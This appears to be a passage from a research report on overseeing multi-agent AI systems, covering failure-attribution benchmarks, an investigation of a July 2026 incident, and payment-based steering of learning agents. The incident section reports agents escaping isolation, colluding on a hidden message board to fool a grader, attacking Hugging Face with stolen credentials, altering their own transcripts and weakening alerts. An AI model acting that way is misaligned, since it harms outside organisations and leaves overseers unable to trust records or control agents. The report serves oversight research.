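For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha equals 1 − D/E, where D is the observed disagreement and E is the disagreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the first round, alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Krippendorff suggested requiring at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones, so the step labels fell slightly below the minimum.

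The annotators then discussed uncertain cases until they all agreed. This makes the final labels more consistent, but annotators can settle on one defensible answer without showing that the others were wrong. It is also unclear how many traces the agreement figures cover. Measuring agreement requires at least two people to label the same trace, but Chen and colleagues say they divided the first-round traces evenly among three annotators.

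Some apparent mistakes by the automated methods may therefore be reasonable disagreements. If 20% of failures had two equally good answers and the labels listed only one, a method that always gave a good answer would score about 90%. Such disagreements can't explain a step accuracy of 30%, but they make differences of a few points between methods hard to interpret.

Papers also define the cause of a failure differently, which adds to the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) labels the step where an error first entered a run, and notes that this step can come before the decisive error, so the two labels can differ without contradicting each other. In the bulletin example, a method that named the researcher would be right by Who&When's definition and wrong by TraceElephant's.

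One way to avoid relying on human judgement is to insert a known error into a run and see whether the run fails. Who&When Pro, a successor benchmark, contains 12,326 labels made this way, according to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026). But artificial errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *BLADE* (2026) had to remove data that was left over from building the benchmark and would have revealed where the errors were. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even some of these failures have more than one acceptable attribution.

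### The best results of late 2026

In October 2026, Liao and colleagues reported that EMFA, without being given the correct answers, found the right step in 32.8% of Who&When's Magentic-One failures and 50.0% of those from algorithm-built teams. The best methods in Zhang and colleagues' tests without the correct answers had scored 8.8% and 16.6%. Both sets of tests used GPT-4o, so the improvement seems to come from the method rather than a better model.

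The 50% figure needs context. Logs from the algorithm-built teams have at most 10 steps, and random guessing finds the right step 19% of the time. Magentic-One's logs average about 52 steps, which is probably closer to what an overseer would face. On those logs, EMFA got only two more of the 58 failures right than the previous best method did.

DCFA, from September 2026, reached 53.2% on the short logs and 24.1% on the long ones. It uses the correct answer, and each figure comes from whichever of six models did best on those logs.

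| Method and data | Correct answer supplied | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once, Who&When (2025) | In half the tests | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step, Who&When (2025) | In half the tests | 32% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, inputs and metadata hidden | Yes | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full traces | Yes | 66% | 30% |
| TraceElephant, with re-running | Yes | 67% | 33% |
| DCFA, Who&When, short logs | Yes | Not reported | 53.2% |
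| DCFA, Who&When, long logs | Yes | Not reported | 24.1% |
| EMFA, Who&When, short logs | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| EMFA, Who&When, long logs | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |

The TraceElephant rows aren't directly comparable with the others because TraceElephant covers different failures and defines the responsible step differently. The results for EMFA and DCFA come from the teams that developed them.

Newer models alone haven't solved the problem. *ReCast* (2026) tested step-by-step reading with three 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and found average step accuracies between 11% and 32% across Who&When and TraceElephant. EMFA did worse with three newer models than with GPT-4o, possibly because Liao and colleagues developed its instructions with GPT-4o in mind.

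### Testing a suspected cause by re-running

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can establish the cause of a failure just by reading a finished trace. A suspicious step may have occurred in a run that failed for another reason. They want investigators to restore the agents to their state at that step, change only the suspected cause, and let them continue.

A single re-run can be misleading, because agents behave partly at random. Suppose a team completes a task 60% of the time. If it fails once and the overseer changes an irrelevant step and re-runs the rest, there is a 60% chance that the team will succeed and the step will wrongly appear to have caused the failure. The overseer therefore has to compare many runs with the change to many without it. If a correction raised the success rate from 60% to 80%, the overseer would need about 80 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting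 the difference. Testing every step of a 30-step trace this way would take about 2,500 runs, so it makes sense to read the trace first to narrow down the suspect steps.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) studied 47 failed runs by coding agents. It estimated the agent's chance of success by repeatedly continuing each run from various points, then looked for the step where that chance fell. In one 41-step run, the agent began with a 50% chance of success and made its decisive error at step 13, but the first explicit sign of failure came at step 19. Locating that error took 232 continuations. Across all 47 runs, the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through.

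The overseer also has to restore the original situation accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments from a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one five times. The five copies always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. Agreement among copies therefore does not show that the restoration is accurate. The copies differed from the original because the saved state left out the position of the random number generator. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

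The practical effect of this error is uncertain because the differences never changed the final result and the test used a fixed program instead of a language model. Still, the test shows that comparing restored copies only with one another isn't enough.

Changing what an agent reads also doesn't undo what has already happened. If a buyer has ordered paper because of the false €29 figure, correcting the bulletin and re-running from that point would leave the agents with an order that no longer makes sense to them. To measure the error's full effect, the overseer would have to restart from before the order.

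*CARE* (2026), which describes customer-service agents in commercial use, applies the same approach to parts of a system. Where feasible, its method re-runs a failure while changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. It also has a label for failures with several causes or an unknown cause. This helps avoid retraining a model to work around a broken tool.

### When the trace crosses company boundaries

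The failures in Who&When and TraceElephant all come from systems that the researchers ran themselves. When several companies are involved, an overseer has less evidence and the companies have more reason to dispute it.

Suppose the researcher belongs to a price-data company, the checker to a purchasing firm and the writer to the marketplace operator. The operator sees the figure of €29, the checker's approval and the published bulletin. Under TraceElephant's rule, the checker is responsible if it received a link to the supplier's page and was told to compare the figure with it. If the checker received only the figure and was told to check the formatting, it could not have caught the mistake, and the researcher is responsible. The outputs are the same in both cases, so the operator needs the checker's inputs to know which case occurred.

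When inputs and metadata were hidden in TraceElephant's tests, accuracy was 54% for identifying the responsible agent and 17% for identifying the step. These figures are a rough guide to the marketplace, but they may be too high, because the tests still included every agent's outputs and the correct answer. The operator has no logs from 80 of its agents, and two firms may not even agree on whether a trade went wrong.

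A record of which agents contacted each other is sometimes enough to start assigning responsibility for a failure. *AgentWebBench* (2026) studies a user's agent that gets information from other agents, each representing a website. In search and recommendation tasks, it attributes a failure to the user's agent if that agent never contacted a website agent that had a right answer, and to the website agents otherwise. The rule is crude, because a website agent might reply correctly and the user's agent might ignore it. Applying the rule requires knowing which websites had a right answer, but not access to either side's instructions.

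The operator can't re-run another firm's agent, and if that firm re-ran it for the operator, it might again report a false result. Even an honest firm may be unable to reproduce the original run if it uses a model hosted by a vendor. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may not be possible with hosted models.

The choice of rule also affects how firms behave. If the firm that made the earliest error is always responsible, firms further down the chain have little reason to check what they receive. If responsibility passes to the firm that should have caught the error, a firm can avoid it by never agreeing to check anything. The operator could address both problems by stating in its terms of use which firm must verify which figures. It could then use the inputs that firms already keep under its plan to see whether they did so.

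Some cases will remain unresolved. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) gives the example of two systems whose records conflict about whether a shipment took place. It allows an investigator to mark such a case as contested instead of deciding that an agent succeeded or failed. The marketplace operator could also mark cases as contested. It might hold a disputed payment while the firms produce more records, and suspend an agent only when it has evidence beyond a language model's reading of the trace.

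## Reconstructing a large incident from incomplete records

An investigator may be able to read everything a small team of agents did, but the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents and far more text than people could read. The records were also incomplete and in places false.

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Many of them had tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible to complete in the required way, so they worked together to fool the software they believed would grade them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grading worked. Hugging Face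 shut out the last of them on 13 July.

OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that early signals could have led to a faster response. On 27 June, responders investigating an alert found agents in an earlier run of the same test using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. These shared identifiers linked the two investigations.

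OpenAI also brought in two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine, agreed seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report.

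### From log entries to a history

The first main source was a copy of the storage area that had served as the message board. It contained about 20 million entries. Agents started their messages with the same two letters, so the investigators could narrow the search to 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators grouped the fragments into 5,855 files and could decode 4,489 of them.

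The rest included about 63,000 individual messages according to the report's main text, but the message categories in its appendix add up to nearly 71,000. Either way, counting raw entries would have given at least 15 times the actual number of messages and files.

The second source was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators used them to work out which agents wrote and read which messages. For each stretch of a transcript, a language model picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. Software then linked the two lists across agents. This method found about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages. That was too many, probably because it included messages that agents had tried but failed to post.

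Matching messages to agents showed that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the board, was the name of an agent. The investigators had assumed it was a stage of some joint project. The name usually referred to a coordinator that sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator, but the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 49%.

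The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them. Agents sometimes saw the real time while working, for example in a web server's reply, and the researchers interpolated between these known times. If an agent saw 12:00 at step 100 and 12:20 at step 140, the method would place step 110 at 12:05.

To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered times that were easy to estimate because they had close neighbours. OpenAI also looked up the correct times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. The estimates are good enough to show hundreds of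 agents joining the attack on 11 July, but not always to show which of two agents had an idea first.

### How much the records covered

The investigators checked whether they had the right transcripts by taking random messages from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. If transcripts were missing, there would be messages they couldn't trace to an agent.

On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched more closely and traced six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. It then supplied a larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board during the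 attack period, and the investigators drew a new random sample of 100 messages.

| Transcripts | Messages checked | Traced | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 285 | 15 about the attack | 3 | 4% to 48% |
| First 285 | The same 15, searched by OpenAI | 6 | 16% to 68% |
| First 285 | About 300 about the attack | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| Final 1,300 | 100 of all kinds, traced to the exact action | 93 | 86.1% to 97.1% |
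| Final 1,300 | The same 100, traced at least to an agent | 99 | 94.6% to 99.97% |

The intervals for the final set are exact binomial intervals. If the true share of traceable actions were 86.1%, a sample of 100 would have a 2.5% chance of containing 93 or more, and if the share were 97.1%, the chance of 93 or fewer would also be 2.5%.

From these counts, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of that activity. The figures differ because some transcripts were incomplete. Three of the messages came from agents whose transcripts ended between 30 minutes and about 3.5 hours before the message appeared. Two came from an agent whose software environment had reset, which erased part of its record. That agent noticed messages on the board that it didn't remember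 sending. A separate estimate put the activity lost to resets at 3% to 4%, which is consistent with the traced sample.

"Well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support, since the interval starts at 94.6%. The appendix's breakdown adds up to 101 messages instead of 100, so the investigators probably counted one twice. Neither problem changes the overall conclusion. However, a language model did the tracing, and the intervals don't account for messages it matched to the wrong agent.

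The test also measures the share of messages, not the share of agents. Suppose 1,000 agents wrote 69 messages each and another 200 wrote three each. An investigator without transcripts from the quieter 200 would be missing a sixth of the agents but less than 1% of the messages. The final set probably doesn't have a gap like this, because the search for board use would also have found agents that mostly read the board.

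The marketplace operator could run a similar check by asking firms for 100 random entries from their logs of messages received, then looking for each message in the sender's log. Because 80 of the 200 agents keep no logs for the operator, about 60 of the 100 messages would have a matching entry if logged and unlogged agents send messages equally often.

### What weakened the evidence

Tracing messages from the board can't reveal communication that took place elsewhere. The same agents had used another message board about five hours before the main one began, and some shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the service that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues found this plausible but didn't check it carefully. Their scans of the transcripts suggest that only a small minority of the relevant messages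 went through channels outside that service.

The copy of the board might also have been incomplete. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained access that could have let them delete or edit messages. The investigators saw that agents had tried and failed to do this earlier. They think major changes are unlikely, but they had no transcripts from 19 July.

The most unusual problem was that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%. Every case they found was a small, obvious test. The true number is probably higher, because their search missed some cases they already knew about, including one by the agent that started the board. Careful changes might leave no sign. Wijk and colleagues argue that a jump from obvious tests to undetectable changes is unlikely, because they would expect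 to have seen some attempts of intermediate skill.

In the cases the investigators read, the agents wanted to deceive the automated grader, not people. They believed it would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, although OpenAI wasn't running any such check. Many also edited log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the investigators' transcripts, which a separate system recorded. This supports keeping logs where agents can't change them, though the 96 altered transcripts show that a separate recorder can still receive false information.

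### AI systems as analysts

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Even at 3 million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours per transcript, or 195,000 hours for all 1,300. At the $40 an hour assumed for the marketplace's reviewers, that would cost nearly $8 million.

The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of API credits, which OpenAI supplied for free, or roughly $300 per transcript.

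The analysts made 12 sweeps through the full set, each looking for one type of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. In each sweep, the model listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The sweeps produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. The investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the sweeps.

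Some of the analysts' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The first sweep for deception missed the altered records. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

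Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysts created a further problem, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of an analyst lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. A second, unrelated model might have been a useful check.

The investigators spot-checked the work by reading many messages and selected parts of transcripts. Analysts had chosen most of those parts, so these checks were better at catching false claims than at finding behaviour the analysts had missed. The investigators also read some randomly chosen passages, but these covered only a tiny fraction of the text.

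They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They also say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. The counts and timelines they tested separately, such as the coverage figures, therefore deserve more trust than the analysts' descriptions of how particular agents behaved.

### What the investigators could not establish

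The investigators could describe some agents' roles but didn't know how much those roles mattered. The coordinator's share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, when other agents were directing the attack. If the coordinator had been absent, another agent might have taken its place from the start. Wijk and colleagues also couldn't tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The 11 agents that the analysts ranked as the attack's main coordinators had all stopped by early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

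Re-running the agents from an earlier point might have helped answer these questions. But the investigators couldn't use the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They therefore couldn't look for a decisive error by removing the coordinator and checking whether the attack still happened.

The evidence about motives is better. In their written reasoning, the agents repeatedly said that they joined because the attack might help everyone cheat the grader, and because they were inclined to help their peers. Written reasoning can be misleading, as it was among the pricing agents that wrote about price wars but never waged them. But here the agents seemed to assume that the grader wouldn't read their reasoning, and a sweep found no sign that they had tailored it. It is still unclear why they assumed this, or why they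 were so willing to help one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part, although agents recognised that it was outside their task. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

The investigation didn't cover how training produced this behaviour. OpenAI reports that it had trained the internal model for persistence and for collaboration among agents, partly during a period when agents had access to an unauthorised message board and the internet. That training could plausibly explain the behaviour, but Wijk and colleagues didn't check whether it did. A convincing test would compare the model with one trained in the same way but without access to the board. Wijk and colleagues also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances,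 or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

### OpenAI's wider review

OpenAI is investigating the wider pattern itself by searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for other unauthorised activity by its agents. The marketplace would take more than 5,000 years to accumulate that much data if it stored the full text of every log entry, at 24 gigabytes a day.

Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that OpenAI had contacted more than 100 organisations by 26 September 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* adds that OpenAI expects the review to take months and that the Hugging Face attack is still the most severe case it has found.

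Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, gives an example of how slowly cases emerge. In June, agents accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical bushfire data. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September and told the state government after a 48-hour review. It had already notified five other Australian government sites. The number of organisations contacted so far therefore depends on how far the search has progressed, and is only a minimum for the number affected. At $500,000 a day, six months of review would cost about $90 million.

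OpenAI also tested a new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This suggests that the records contained enough evidence for a timely warning. But OpenAI already knew about the attack when it ran the test, and replaying a single incident can't show how often the system would raise false alarms.

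Future investigators may also find gaps in the alerts. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI has found agents weakening its internal monitoring.

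## Steering with payments, advice and information

One way to steer a population is to change what the agents earn or what they know. For example, the marketplace operator could charge lower fees to agents that act in a certain way, or publish information that helps them coordinate.

### Paying agents to reach a better outcome

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) study a mediator that watches agents play the same game many times. The mediator may pay or advise the agents, but it doesn't act for them and can't fine them. It wants them to settle on a particular Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. The steering problem is to get them there while the average payment per round shrinks towards zero.

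The stag hunt is a simple example. Two hunters choose at the same time whether to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each earns 1. A hunter who chooses hare earns 0.6 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone earns nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. In the marketplace, hunting stag could mean delaying an order so that two firms can share a full lorry, which saves money only if the other firm waits too.

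Zhang and colleagues assume only that the agents are no-regret learners. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its single best action every round, with the other agents' moves unchanged. If an agent earned 70 over 100 rounds and would have earned 80 by always hunting stag, its regret is 10, or 0.1 per round. A no-regret learner's average regret per round goes to zero over time.

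Two agents that both hunt hare have no regret, because each would earn nothing by hunting stag alone, so they can stay in this worse equilibrium indefinitely. To move them, the mediator pays a stag hunter a small bonus, a, when the other agent also hunts stag, and 0.6 + a when the other hunts hare.

| An agent's earnings, with payments | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 1 + a | 0.6 + a |
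| Hunts hare | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Hunting stag is now better by at least *a*, whatever the other agent does. The 0.6 payment insures an agent against a partner that doesn't cooperate, and the mediator rarely has to pay it once both agents hunt stag. In 2004, Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed the idea of insurance that costs nothing at the target equilibrium.

Suppose each agent's regret after T rounds is at most √T, which is roughly what standard learning algorithms achieve. An agent loses at least a each time it hunts hare, so it can do this at most √T/a times, or in at most 1/(a√T) of all rounds. The average payment to each agent is then at most a + 0.6/(a√T). A larger bonus a allows fewer deviations but costs more in every round that goes to plan. With a = T^(−1/4), the share of rounds with deviations and the average payment both shrink at the rate T^(−1/4).

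| Rounds | Bonus a | Rounds in which an agent hunts hare, at most | Average payment to each agent, at most | Total payment to each agent, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 | 38% | 0.60 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.16 | 1,600 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 0.016 | 1.6 million |

These are worst-case limits, and agents might switch much sooner. Still, the guarantee is of little use for slow interactions. Two firms that order paper weekly would take a year to reach 50 rounds, and even then the mediator might still be paying each of them as much as hunting hare is worth. They would need nearly 200 years to reach 10,000 rounds, while agents that traded every minute would need a week.

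The mediator also has to know what the agents earn. If it underestimates the value of a hare at 0.5, it will insure stag hunters for too little, and once the bonus falls below 0.1, it will again be an equilibrium for both agents to hunt hare. Overestimating the value at 0.7 does much less harm, because the mediator pays the extra insurance only when somebody deviates. An operator that is unsure of its customers' profits should therefore set the insurance on the high side.

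### What payments cannot do

Any fixed total budget is too small if the game runs for enough rounds. In the stag hunt, both agents can keep hunting hare unless the mediator offers a lone stag hunter more than 0.6. Suppose that whenever it does, one agent hunts stag and collects the payment while the other still hunts hare. A mediator with a budget of 60 can afford this fewer than 100 times, and both agents hunt hare in every round after that. The paid rounds add only a bounded amount to the agents' regret, so their average regret still goes to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove the general result with a similar argument.

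Steering is harder in games with several moves, such as negotiations. The marketplace operator might see the moves agents make, but not what they would have done if the negotiation had gone differently. Zhang and colleagues show that, in this situation, no fixed limit on the payment per round is high enough to steer the agents in every game.

Their example is a stag hunt with n agents. In most rounds, a randomly chosen agent plays alone and earns 0.5 for choosing hare or nothing for choosing stag. On average, in one round out of n + 1, all the agents play in turn, starting with one chosen at random. Each earns 1 if they all choose stag, but if any agent chooses hare, the round ends immediately and everyone earns nothing. The agents can't tell which kind of round they are in.

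Suppose all the agents currently choose hare. The mediator could reward an agent for choosing stag when it plays alone, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched to stag, because agents would still play some rounds alone. The only payment that would stop is one for choosing stag at the start of a group round in which the next agent chooses hare. An agent starts a group round only 1/n as often as it plays alone, and choosing stag loses it 0.5 each time it plays alone, so this payment must exceed n/2. With 100 agents, that is more than 50 times the most that any agent can earn from the game itself in one round.

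The mediator can still succeed if the limit on each payment grows in proportion to T^(1/8), where T is the number of rounds. Average payments and deviations then shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/8). This guaranteed rate is very slow: ignoring constants, T^(−1/8) takes 10 quadrillion rounds to fall to 0.01, while T^(−1/4) takes 100 million.

Large payments also encourage fraud. Under this scheme, agents that follow the plan receive the large payment whenever another agent departs from it. If the payment is 10 and the game never pays more than 1, two agents could take turns departing and average at least 5 each. The theorem assumes that agents don't build up regret, which rules this out because each agent would have earned even more by never departing. But an overseer worried about collusion can't assume that agents won't cooperate to extract payments. In the two-player stag hunt, this would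 be profitable only if the insurance were above about 1.4.

Some outcomes require advice as well as payment. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, gain 1 each if they match and lose 1 each if they don't, and a third party is harmed whenever they match. The best equilibrium for the third party is for both agents to choose at random, so that they match only half the time. But the agents can match on A in every round without regret, and the mediator would have to offer one of them more than 2 to switch. Zhang and colleagues prove that a mediator using payments alone must accept either too much matching or payments that never shrink.

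With advice, the mediator can toss a coin for each agent and privately recommend A or B. An agent told to choose A knows its partner is equally likely to choose either, so it loses nothing by complying, and a small bonus makes complying strictly better. Following the advice is one definite strategy, which the mediator can support with a bonus and insurance, as in the stag hunt. The same method works for any equilibrium in which each agent does best to follow its recommendations if the others follow theirs.

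In games with a single move, the mediator can work out the best equilibrium while it steers instead of choosing a target beforehand, though the guarantees then improve at the slower rate of T^(−1/6). Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it can do the same in longer games when it sees only the moves.

### When the overseer sees only a team's total

The payments described so far depend on knowing what each agent did. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström analysed the case where only the team's total output can be observed.

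Suppose four agents can each add 10 to a team's output at a cost of 6. If they all work, they produce 40 at a cost of 24, for a gain of 16. But if the overseer divides the output equally, each agent gets back only 2.5 of the 10 it adds, which is less than its cost of 6, so no agent works, whatever the others do.

No other way of sharing out the whole output would get all four to work. If one agent stops, output falls to 30. To deter this, the overseer would have to cut that agent's pay by at least 6, and since it can't tell which agent stopped, it would have to cut everyone's pay by at least 6, or 24 in total. Output falls by only 10, so the overseer must withhold at least 14 of the remaining 30 from the agents.

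One solution is to pay each agent a bonus of 10 only if the total reaches 40. When the other three work, an agent that stops saves 6 but loses 10, so full effort is an equilibrium. But the team is now in a four-player stag hunt, where no effort is also an equilibrium because an agent that works alone spends 6 and earns nothing.

If the overseer could see who had worked, it could promise to compensate each agent that worked if others did not, which would cost little when they all worked. If it sees only the team's total output, any such compensation also goes to agents that did nothing. To make working the better choice whatever the others do, it would have to raise everyone's pay by at least 6 for each additional agent that worked. When all four worked, each would receive at least 24, so the overseer would pay at least 96 for a team that produces 40. This is a good reason to keep records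 of each agent's contribution even when nothing has gone wrong.

Accidental failures can also make the bonus ineffective. If each agent's work fails one time in eight, all four succeed only 59% of the time. The expected bonus is then 5.9, less than the cost of working.

### Changing what agents know

A mediator can steer agents by choosing what to tell them instead of changing what they earn. Economists call this information design. Suppose the marketplace operator knows which new suppliers are reliable, and 30% of them are. Purchasing agents place a trial order only if they think a supplier is at least 50% likely to be reliable. They never try a new supplier without information from the operator, but if it tells them which ones are reliable, they try that 30%.

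If the operator wants as many trial orders as possible, it could do better by committing to recommend every reliable supplier and three in seven of the unreliable ones. Out of 100 new suppliers, it would then recommend 60, half of them reliable. Each recommended supplier would have a 50% chance of being reliable, so agents would try all 60. The operator wouldn't have to lie about its rule, but half of the trial orders would go to unreliable suppliers. Whether that serves the buyers depends on the operator's goals.

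At exactly 50%, the agents have no reason to prefer ordering to not ordering. The standard theory assumes that they follow the recommendation anyway. Zhang and colleagues instead use small payments to make following it the better choice. The agents also have to trust the operator to keep to its rule, because the operator would be tempted to recommend every supplier.

*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies two players deciding whether to invest when only the mediator knows if conditions are good. It shows that the mediator cannot bring about some outcomes with advice alone, or even with advice and payments whose average per round shrinks to zero. To reach those outcomes, the mediator must pay at least a certain amount in every round.

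Suppose two agents in a prisoner's dilemma earn 2 each if both cooperate, but an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 3. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, because each agent can gain 1 by defecting. A mediator that wants both to cooperate must therefore make up that difference for each of them in every round. In the stag hunt, by contrast, the agents have no reason to leave the good outcome once they have reached it.

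Yorulmaz and colleagues also add one round of information design before the repeated game begins, to give the players a better starting point. This reduces their bound on deviations by a constant factor. For example, if it raised the initial probability of the better of two actions from 50% to 90%, the bound would fall by about 28% (at 95% confidence). Because the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, the players would need about half as many rounds to reach the same bound. This could help in an emergency, but it doesn't make any new outcomes reachable.

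### Agents that learn in unknown ways

A no-regret learner generally has to take its whole history into account, but many simpler learners respond only to their latest results. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose next strategy depends only on their current strategy and rewards. The mediator doesn't know which learning rule the agents use, but it has a list of candidates that includes the right one. It can practise on simulations of each candidate before its single attempt with the real agents.

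In one experiment, two agents played a stag hunt for 500 steps and learned either slowly or fast. Huang and colleagues compared payment strategies designed for each speed with one that kept updating its estimate of the speed. A strategy succeeded if total earnings came within 0.01 of the best possible.

| Payment strategy | Slow learners: success rate | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success rate | Fast learners: cost |
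|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Updates its estimate | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Wrongly assuming that the agents learned fast was costly. When the agents did learn fast, updating the estimate of their learning speed cost about a quarter less than always assuming they were slow, but this approach failed more often when they learned slowly. An overseer that cares more about reliability than cost might simply assume that the agents learn slowly.

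Agents might also learn slowly on purpose. In another experiment, some of ten simulated agents reduced their learning rates when payments were high, which could earn them more payments. Below a certain payment they behaved like the others, so the mediator had to offer enough to expose them. When it chose payments to reveal the agents' types, it identified them almost perfectly within 30 steps, compared with more than 300 when it varied payments at random. Here too, an overseer can distinguish two kinds of agent only by intervening.

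With hundreds of agents, tracking each one's strategy is impractical. In *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, Widmer, Huang and He (2025) study very large populations in which each agent responds to the overall behaviour of the rest. In every round, the mediator sees the population's overall behaviour and the actions and approximate rewards of one randomly chosen agent. At first it doesn't know the rules of the game or the agents' own rewards, so it has to steer the agents partly to learn about them. Widmer and colleagues prove that the average gap between the population's behaviour and the best outcome still goes to zero. The average cost approaches that of a comparison scheme that holds the agents at the target by cancelling out differences in their own rewards.

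That is closer to the marketplace operator's position, since the operator sees every trade and has logs from some agents. But the 120 agents with logs aren't a random sample of the 200, and the logs don't show how much profit a purchase brought. The result also requires agents to have low regret over every long stretch of rounds, not just overall. An agent could earn 100 more than the best fixed action over its first 500 rounds and 100 less over the next 500, and so have no regret in total while responding badly to the latest payments.

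### Do language-model agents fit the assumptions?

The first evidence on regret was fairly encouraging. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and three weaker models on repeated decisions and games. In each round, the model received the past results and chose its next action. In most settings, the models' regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and in most of the games it was often lower than that of standard no-regret algorithms.

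One exception came when the researchers always penalised whichever of two actions GPT-4 had just favoured. They couldn't rule out that its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. This matters for steering because other agents may also react to what an agent does, and the mediator may adjust its payments in response.

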